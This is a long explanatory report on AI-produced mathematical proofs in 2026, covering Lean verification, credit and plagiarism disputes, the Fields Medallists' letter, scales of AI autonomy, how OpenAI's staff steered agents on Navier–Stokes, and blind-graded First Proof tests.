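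OpenAI's repository lists a complete Lean proof, with no "sorry", for each of the ten main results. So if the formal statement is right, the theorem would still hold even if the write-up had reversed a condition. The Sienickis don't say whether the Lean proof contains this lemma, and it doesn't have to, because a formal proof can take a different route from the paper. If the lemma is there, looking it up would have been a quick way to test the objection.

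The most serious remaining reservation is about Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The problem is to find the largest volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. Neither reviewer found a mistake. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because the manuscript compresses several steps so much that a reader can't check them.

The reviews vary in depth, and three chapters had only one each. The Sienickis also organised the project and wrote some of the reviews, so their summary is not an independent verdict. The papers that other mathematicians wrote afterwards are stronger evidence for some of the theorems:

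- OpenAI's model proved that it is hard to find even roughly the nearest point of an n-dimensional lattice, with "roughly" meaning within a factor of n^(1/400). A later paper by Song raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8). If Song used the same definitions and assumptions, this implies the original result.
- Zhou found a separate counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, about recovering a group from an algebra built out of it. The conjecture would stay false even if OpenAI's proof had a flaw. But Zhou gives one pair of groups and OpenAI an infinite family, so the larger claim still depends on OpenAI's proof.

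Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes the work independent of OpenAI's project but not of OpenAI's models.

### The dispute over credit

The reviewers of another chapter thought the theorem was correct but wanted the manuscript to distinguish its new constructions from established methods. Specialists in two other fields made the same kind of complaint much more forcefully.

One of the ten results answers an old question about groups, which are systems of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. A group is sofic if simpler, finite systems can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians did not know whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model constructed one that isn't.

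The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read it as he would a colleague's paper. He and others found that its key step combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. He objected mainly to the publicity. OpenAI had first said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but Fournier-Facio argued that the two papers showed people had not been stuck. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the manuscript to credit the ideas.

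Most readers would have taken the original wording to mean that the field had stalled, and only a specialist could have told them otherwise. The wording may still be defensible on a narrow reading of "the main result", since neither earlier paper produced a non-sofic group.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof of OpenAI's result on packing spheres in high dimensions depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. He called this effectively plagiarism and said that it "points to research misconduct".

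An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. OpenAI also changed the announcement, which now says only that each result resolves or substantially advances a long-standing problem. The new wording addresses Miller and Fournier-Facio's criticism better than the statement does, because they had not questioned whether the results were correct.

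The non-sofic group is still important, and the people best placed to see which ideas in the proof were borrowed thought the combination worth building on. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". He and Gábor Kun then used its mechanism to find new examples, and Fournier-Facio wrote a follow-up paper.

### Two laboratories, one theorem

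Outsiders can learn something different when two companies prove the same theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether n switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three switches to be in a stated position. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with n. A method that takes 2^(√n) steps would refute this but would still be far too slow to show that P equals NP.

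The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release.

Once Lean has accepted one proof, a second adds little confidence that the formal theorem follows from the axioms. It adds more confidence that the formal statement is correct, because two teams that write their statements separately would have to make the same mistake. A second proof also makes it less likely that the first success was a fluke of one system. The two proofs are not fully independent, since the companies' models learn from much of the same literature. Anthropic's date rules out copying from OpenAI's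 release, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the date.

The simpler proofs are evidence of understanding, because a mathematician normally has to know what a step is for before leaving it out. Shortening a proof by machine is weaker evidence. The 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof is a tiny fraction of the length of the original, but it still doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

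A month later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This conjecture from the 1970s is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to compute the determinant of a large table, but the new theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

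Specialists also know how a new theorem affects older ones. One of OpenAI's ten August results was that certain formulas for the permanent of an n-by-n table need at least about n⁴/log n operations. VP ≠ VNP largely supersedes that result. The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did more damage to one of the follow-ups to the unit distance result, which shows that a geometric problem is hard if a stronger form of the hypothesis holds. The stronger form is now known to be false too, so the paper no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. Both theorems would still pass a check in Lean.

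### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps finding that it leaves something out. He ends up with five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. The community digests the proof, accepts it and starts to use its ideas.
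5. The result enters the standard theory, usually in a more general form and with a better proof than the first one.

The unit distance result had already reached the third stage when OpenAI announced it, because the companion paper was ready. The follow-up papers belong to the fourth stage. The Riemann proof passed the second stage within about a day, but could not advance further until there was a readable account of it.

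AI has sped up the first two stages most, and Tao expects proofs to pile up at each later stage, which he calls "proof indigestion". Sites such as Bloom's already hold dozens of AI-written proofs. No expert has yet volunteered to vouch for many of them, and several come from people who say they are not qualified to check them.

Better writing by AI would help with the third stage, but Tao sees a danger in prose that is too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, their writing tends to show it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. Referees can catch this, which is one reason the First Proof challenge's referees assess exposition as well as correctness.

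Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

### Does a proof that nobody understands count?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days.

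The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people could not do it without finding new methods, which others then studied, simplified and taught. An AI system can produce the solution without any of this happening. They add that hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

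Cohn (2026) says in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". He grants that AI solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas. But someone has to extract those ideas from messy calculations, and mathematicians get less credit for that than for the original discovery. His example of a proof without impact is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which the wider community has never been able to follow.

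The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians who cannot follow Mochizuki's argument also don't know whether his theorem is true, so they can't safely use it. A Lean proof removes that doubt. Anyone can now build on the Riemann hypothesis, and many earlier theorems that assumed it no longer need the assumption.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that verified machine proofs add to the tools mathematicians can use. He says that mathematicians already routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and that the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. But different people understood different parts of the classification, whereas a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands any part of.

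In the same post, Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than output but finds the letter evasive. He writes that universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for output for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it.

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who want to solve problems mainly because it leads to understanding. He says the letter seems to treat attitudes like his as wrong, and he worries that the dispute could split the profession.

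In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich doubts that expert reading can rescue AI mathematics. He argues that people come to understand a proof by writing it themselves, and that checking large numbers of machine-written papers will be too dull to attract anyone. He also points out that Tao's published explanation of the Jacobian counterexample was, by Tao's own account, a report of ideas he got from an AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

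A mathematician has understood a proof if she can answer questions about it unaided, adapt it to a new problem or see why it fails for a similar one. Where the explanation she read came from matters less, though not every explanation signed by a human counts as independent evidence.

Much of the disagreement is over what "solution" means. A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish that it is true even if nobody had read the proof, but an unread proof would have achieved very little so far if the point of the problem was to make mathematicians find better methods. It seems most accurate to call such a problem solved and to say separately that nobody understands the proof yet.

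In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new methods in 38 of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release, trying to separate new lemmas and constructions from known tools and new combinations of those tools. Xie leaves it to later study to check whether these finds are valid and new, but has applied one lemma to a different problem, on the limits of simple computing circuits.

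## Establishing how much of the work people did

A published proof rarely shows which ideas came from the model and which from the person using it, and the list of authors doesn't help. In early 2026 the mathematician Tony Feng released a paper under his own name about eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced all of the mathematics. They think only people should be authors, because an author has to answer for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work.

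Finding out who did what requires records of how the proof was produced. People can contribute at seven points, and each kind of contribution leaves different evidence.

| What people may do | What to ask for | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | The reason for the choice, and a list of the other problems tried | Hunches or rumours that a solution is near |
| Correct or sharpen the statement | The exact text the model received | Wordings that people tried earlier |
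| Suggest a method | Every prompt, with any attached files | Ideas the model absorbed in training |
| Steer between attempts | Full, dated transcripts of every session | Discussions among the people involved |
| Select the best output | The number of runs, and the outputs nobody used | Runs on other models |
| Repair errors | The model's raw answer, to compare with the published proof | How hard each repair was |
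| Write up the result | The drafts | Which explanations came from an AI system |

Selecting an output is a mathematical contribution only if it takes judgement. If a model writes 100 proofs and Lean accepts one, nobody has contributed to the mathematics, although the 99 failures count towards the success rate. An expert who reads all 100 and finds the one that works has contributed the checking.

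How much people typed is a poor measure of how much they helped. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, and a model takes a day to exhaust each one. A user who knows from experience which of them will work can save up to nine days with one sentence. A user who writes a ten-page prompt that only repeats the definitions and tells the model to be careful may not save any time.

### Scales of autonomy

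Feng and colleagues propose rating every AI-assisted result on two scales, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. A letter gives the autonomy:

- **H**, primarily human: people supplied the core mathematics, and AI helped at most with things like literature searches, basic calculations or routine proofs.
- **C**, collaboration: people and AI each contributed something essential.
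- **A**, essentially autonomous: AI produced the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

A number from 0 to 4 rates a result's significance. Level 0 is an olympiad problem or a student exercise, level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper, level 2 is publishable, level 3 belongs in one of the five leading journals, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The team rated its solutions to Erdős Problems 652, 654 and 1040 as A0, its solution to Problem 1051 as A1 and the eigenweights paper as A2. Readers told only that an A0 result was "autonomous" may greatly overestimate its significance.

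Level A allows people to pose the question, correct minor slips and write the paper. Level H includes results where a conversation with a model led a mathematician to the key idea but the model contributed no mathematics of its own, even if the research would not have happened without AI.

A single letter leaves out a lot, so the team also suggests a "human-AI interaction card", which lists the important exchanges in order. The short card for the eigenweights paper shows that a person asked for the eigenweights of one family of groups, Aletheia solved the problem correctly, and the person then asked the same question about two more families.

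A second card describes a paper about networks by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo. In a reversal of the usual roles, Aletheia supplied a high-level outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas, and Lee and Seo worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some parts. Feng and colleagues rate this paper C2. They mention in a footnote that Lee and Seo had given the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. The card doesn't list those other attempts, so someone who read only the card would not know that people had selected the output.

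For results at level C or A, the team suggests publishing at least the raw prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas. This would be a big improvement on most announcements, but it lets the people making the claim decide which exchanges those are. The team points out that AI companies have an obvious incentive to exaggerate what their models did. Mathematicians have one too, because a paper gets more attention if AI seems to have played a large part.

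Good records also let other people repeat the work. Feng and colleagues gave the prompts behind their papers to Gemini Deep Think, another DeepMind agent, which used the same underlying model and a similar amount of computing power. Deep Think failed on all three eigenweights prompts, which suggests that Aletheia's harness contributed to those results. The exchanges between people and AI behind a paper that generalises Problem 1051 were too messy to repeat exactly.

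Other scales use similar numbers for different things, so "level 4 autonomy" means little unless the reader knows which scale it refers to. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* has six levels, from 0, where AI performs only the calculations and searches that people request, to 5, where it also identifies important problems without human intervention. A result can therefore be A on the DeepMind scale and well below 5 on this one just because a person chose the question. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, the top level is 4, and at that level a person still regularly reads the agent's report and adjusts the plan.

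### Autonomy and difficulty

In January 2026 Tao looked at the Erdős problems that people had solved with AI and noticed a trade-off. The more AI had contributed to a solution, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. He described four groups, starting with the most autonomous:

1. AI systems working alone found short solutions that mostly followed a standard technique, often one that somebody had already used for a very similar result.
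2. AI systems modified existing solutions, for example by turning a partial solution into a full one.
3. People and AI tools worked together in complicated ways on moderately difficult, new solutions, with AI supplying crucial calculations or key steps.
4. People wrote difficult research papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for code, pictures or references.

The trade-off soon changed. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture after what Scientific American calls "a straightforward query". The magazine describes this as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had found it without AI. That would make it roughly A3. In March, Feng and colleagues had said that no autonomous result had come close to that level. By October, OpenAI could release hundreds of manuscripts, almost all from a single simple prompt.

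Sometimes the AI system changed the problem. Anthropic recounts that somebody asked Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", and it instead produced the August result on the zeros of the zeta function. Two Anthropic mathematicians then checked Claude's paper and wrote a concise version of the proof for experts.

Still, people intervened repeatedly in the two most famous results of the autumn, on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. This is only weak evidence that the models needed the help. People have no reason to keep prompting a model that has already produced a proof, so they will mostly steer models through problems that a simple prompt failed to solve. The trade-off that Tao saw would then reappear at each new level of difficulty, even as the models improved.

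### The cycle double cover conjecture

The best public example of a fully disclosed prompt comes from July 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its starting point without repeating an edge or passing through any other point twice. The conjecture is that one can choose cycles that together use every edge exactly twice.

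In a cube, for example, the edges around each of the six faces form a cycle, and every edge is in two of these cycles because it borders two faces. The conjecture excludes graphs with a bridge, an edge whose removal would cut part of the graph off from the rest, because no cycle can use a bridge.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains no proof strategy. It names broad approaches, such as flows and embeddings, but recommends none. Most of it is about how to organise the search. The model could run up to 64 agents at once. It had to start them on different approaches, keep most of them from learning which approach was the current favourite, and abandon any route that got stuck on a step as hard as the conjecture itself. In an interview with Howlett (2026) for *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland described most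 of the prompt as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort".

Two parts of the prompt gave more specific help. One told the model to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists". Mathematicians working on a conjecture don't know this, and they may spend years looking for a counterexample. OpenAI didn't know it either, and the run would have been wasted if the conjecture had been false. But since it was true, the model didn't spend any effort trying to disprove it.

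The other was a list of mistakes to check for, such as treating a route that uses an edge twice as a cycle, or relying on a hidden assumption equivalent to the conjecture. Whoever compiled the list knew how proofs in this area go wrong, but that knowledge is more useful for rejecting bad proofs than for finding a good one.

The prompt told the model to spend "at least 8 hours" before giving up, but the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The prompt is therefore a poor guide to how long the model worked. It also doesn't show how many earlier versions OpenAI tried, or how many other problems OpenAI tried them on. It forbids searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which suggests that OpenAI wrote at least part of it for use on several tasks.

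On the DeepMind scale this looks like a clear A for autonomy, provided that OpenAI has disclosed everything people did. An A doesn't mean that all the ideas were new. Howlett reports that the proof combined methods people had tried before and got a little more out of them. The Decoder reports that Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations.

### What OpenAI proved about the Navier–Stokes equations

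It is much harder to tell how much of the work people did on the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid modelled as continuous rather than made of molecules. The prize problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup.

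The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, gives four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth. C and D are that a fluid can break down for some smooth starting motion and some smooth external force. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, and B and D one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in every direction.

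OpenAI's system proved C and D, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster until the speed at its centre becomes infinite. The total energy stays finite. The force has to be smooth because otherwise one could build the breakdown into it.

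This settles the problem as Fefferman stated it but leaves A and B open, since a fluid might break down only under an external force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a singularity in a fluid with no external force, as Quanta Magazine reported.

The strategy of using a force, which Scientific American describes as an often-overlooked piece of the equations, came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into a solution with a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. By 2023 they had used this method on the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid. The remaining step was to make the combined force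 smooth.

According to Quanta, both OpenAI's team and Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman calls the heroes of the story. A log of OpenAI's prompts might not show this large human contribution at all, because the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

### How OpenAI's staff steered the agents

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
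| 15 Aug | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force | Scientific American |
| 28 Aug | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 Sept | OpenAI's researchers hear that somebody has solved two of the prize problems, and start agents on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 5 Sept | The agents find a proof for Navier–Stokes, about 88 hours after the first of them started | OpenAI |
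| 6 Sept | GPT-6 Astra finishes the Lean version after another 17 hours, and OpenAI contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
| 7 Sept, just before midnight | Buckmaster announces the pair's results | Quanta Magazine |
| 8 Sept | OpenAI announces its proof | Quanta Magazine |

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. OpenAI's own account shows that its staff intervened repeatedly over the 88 hours. At the start, they gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the system did not have to decide whether to look for a proof or a breakdown. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

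The staff had also set some agents to work on easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 of these agents showed that the Euler equations can break down with no external force. This surprised the staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

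Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. The group that solved the problem had received this kind of guidance.

OpenAI describes passing on only what the agents themselves had produced, so there is no sign that its staff supplied a mathematical idea. But deciding which problem is close to a solution, and who should hear about which finding, is much of what the head of a research group does. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges being "the output of mathematicians and AI models working together".

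On the DeepMind scale, the result is an A if the agents would have found the proof without the steering, and a C if they would not. OpenAI could find out by running the same model again with only the official problem statement, the same computing budget, and no access to anything published since September. The test would be expensive. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million.

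Complete transcripts would help less here than for a single conversation, because the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds a message, one person would need nearly four working years to read them. A dated list of everything the staff typed, with the number of agents on each problem at the time, would be far shorter, and readers could use it to answer most questions about how the staff steered the agents.

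### The rumours and the unpublished drafts

OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort, and that it later realised they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumours were wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem, not one of the prize problems. But they still gave OpenAI a useful reason to think a prize problem was within reach. Its staff were in much the same position as the model they had told to assume that a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture existed.

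It is less clear whether the rumours also pointed to a particular problem. OpenAI says that it tried all the open prize problems and concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of its agents' success with Euler. It also says that by 6 September the rumour had led it to believe that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, but it does not say when it formed that belief. Buckmaster alleged, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the pair had used a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations.

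Buckmaster was also worried about his own unpublished work. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products during their project and put all their drafts into Codex. He says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. In a statement quoted by Live Science, he says he asked again about training and "did not get an answer".

In its published answer, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. It adds that the proofs differ significantly, and that even the Euler results differ, since the pair's fluid needs an external force and OpenAI's does not.

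Buckmaster has not claimed to know that OpenAI used the drafts, and nothing public shows that it did. The pair had their Euler proof 13 days before OpenAI says it began training the new model, so the dates do not settle the matter. Live Science points out that OpenAI's right to train on the drafts may depend on whether Buckmaster had a business or personal account, which is unclear. Specialists can compare the published proofs for shared steps that are not in the earlier literature. Finding none would be decent evidence that the drafts played little part, but only OpenAI can check what went into the training data.

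If the drafts did help, Buckmaster and Alpöge contributed to OpenAI's proof without anyone at the company entering any of their work into a prompt. Axios raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who decides it isn't safe will also leave fewer records of how she and the AI system divided the work.

### Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof

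Unlike OpenAI's single-prompt results, the Riemann proof came from Alpöge's repeated attempts with Claude. He announced that he had found the proof "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

His share of the work seems to have shrunk as the project went on. Near the end, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He also admits that he released the argument before he had mastered a large body of mathematics around it, so he can hardly have supplied every step himself. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years.

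On this evidence C is the right letter, but it covers a wide range of human involvement. Alpöge may have chosen the overall strategy and left Claude to carry it out, or he may have rejected bad strategies until Claude found a good one. The two cases would imply very different things about what a less expert user could do with the same model. The Lean code and Alpöge's short description fit both accounts equally well. The transcripts of his sessions would show which is closer to the truth, particularly if they include the failed attempts.

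He also works for Anthropic and was describing an Anthropic product shortly after the company's initial public offering, which is a reason to want the transcripts. But he could have claimed much more for Claude than he did. He stressed his own repeated attempts, which made the result a weaker advertisement for the model than a proof from a single prompt would have been.

### What authors should disclose, and who gets the prize

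Mathematicians had started to set rules for disclosure before any of these results appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, grew out of a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It asks authors to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers, covering language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software.

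The declaration does not specify a form for this section or call for prompts, transcripts or the number of runs, so an author could comply by naming only the model and the computing power used. Readers would then know that AI had played a part, but not how large a part. AGMAI later asked AI companies for information that would reveal a good deal more, including the prompts and a summary of the reasoning.

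Like the DeepMind team, the declaration holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, and that authors must answer for both the proofs and the citations. Authors should actively look for the sources behind an AI system's ideas, and say in the paper if they can't trace them. The declaration also suggests that mathematical organisations might require people to describe the central arguments of machine-made proofs, which nobody could yet do for the Riemann proof when it came out.

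If AI systems can never be authors, only a paper's disclosure section will show what they did. Feng's eigenweights paper would have the same kind of byline as a paper written entirely by people. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper names the company as its author, so readers can't tell from the byline which people take responsibility for it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, will eventually have to decide how to divide credit for the proof. According to TVP World, its rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. If the institute wants to reward somebody anyway, it will have to consider Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy made the proof possible but who did not complete it.

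The institute has not yet decided on the Riemann prize, and its decision depends on how much of the proof was Alpöge's. It has time to decide because Alpöge released no conventional paper with his code. Even if he published one immediately, the two years of scrutiny would last until the end of 2028.

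## Controlled tests on problems fixed in advance

Outsiders have had to infer how the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were produced from what OpenAI and Alpöge chose to publish. They can learn far more when they pick the problems, set the budget and run the models themselves, as two groups did in 2026. First Proof, run by university mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions that people have answered but not published, while Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős uses questions that nobody had answered.

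Adamczewski and Bloom, who built FrontierMath Erdős, point out that nobody tries different models on the same problems. They add this missing comparison to Tao's list of four things that announcements leave out. A test with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human help provides it. Readers also learn the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help, because the organisers control all three and report every failure.

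Fuller disclosure by the companies would achieve less. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the results in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts. Even if all 372 had, readers would still have to trust that OpenAI had not first tried the same 4,000 problems with other prompts or models, because no company can prove that it made no other runs.

Choosing the problems in advance also makes it easier to judge how hard they were. Once a solution is public, people can call the problem neglected to play down the result or famous to promote it. First Proof's contributors and Bloom gave their opinions before they knew which problems an AI system would solve.

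### First Proof's first batch

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one in at most five pages and kept the answers encrypted until 14 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, minor theorems that lead up to a larger result. Anyone could enter, and the organisers did not enforce rules or grade entries.

The organisers kept the answers unpublished to prevent contamination, but this did not entirely work. An archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, one of the eleven, contained a sketch of a proof for the first question, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A proof nearly identical to the answer to the ninth question also already existed. When the organisers tried public models, they got a confident proof for every question, but only those for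 the ninth and tenth were correct. The sketch did not help with the first question because the models could not fill in its gaps.

The best-known entry came from OpenAI, but its score is hard to interpret because the answers came from several versions of a model and staff assisted it. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James R. Lee recalls trying out a model that was still in training. It solved two of the problems straight away, and later versions solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate. The company says its staff also suggested retries, chose the best of several attempts, and set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to check and polish the proofs. The prompts OpenAI published "aim to simulate" these interactions and are not a transcript of them.

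OpenAI at first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then decided that the one for the second problem was wrong. It admitted that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". The remaining five are decent evidence of what OpenAI's staff and models could do together in about a week, but weak evidence of what any one model could do alone.

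Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight of the problems" but had also produced thousands of pages of garbage (quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). His count includes any problem that at least one entrant solved. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the entries nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work people had done. They decided to run the next test themselves.

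### The second batch

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new questions for *First Proof Second Batch* from fields as different as probability and topology, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors could show their question to an AI system only if the provider had agreed to keep no record of it. They also promised not to work for AI companies between March and September.

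The organisers then screened the questions by giving several public models up to 30 minutes on each. They dropped two candidates because the models found published results that led quickly to the answer. None of the models solved any of the final ten. The screening makes the test a little harder than a random sample of research questions, since it removes some of the questions that are easiest for AI.

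Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each question. The other three were harnesses from academic teams: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); and Momus, from Princeton. The harnesses could call only publicly available models. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each system once on their own rented servers, with a 24-hour limit and no human input.

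This produced 39 solutions rather than 40, because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. Thirty experts graded the solutions at Harvard without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was so sure an expert could fix it that nobody would need to check the repair.

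Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it was graded as needing minor revisions or better. The referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

| System | Solutions that passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
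| Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Momus may have done badly partly because timeouts corrupted its run. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would probably have solved Problem 6 without the technical fault, since the model it mainly relied on solved it. This is presumably why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best score as six or seven.

The harnesses spent far more than ChatGPT for a small gain, but ProofCouncil's extra spending did lead to the most impressive answer. Problem 5 was to determine whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this for $313 by a different route and obtained a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT's proof misquoted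 a theorem at the crucial step, claiming that a property holds everywhere when the theorem guarantees it only almost everywhere. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot this error.

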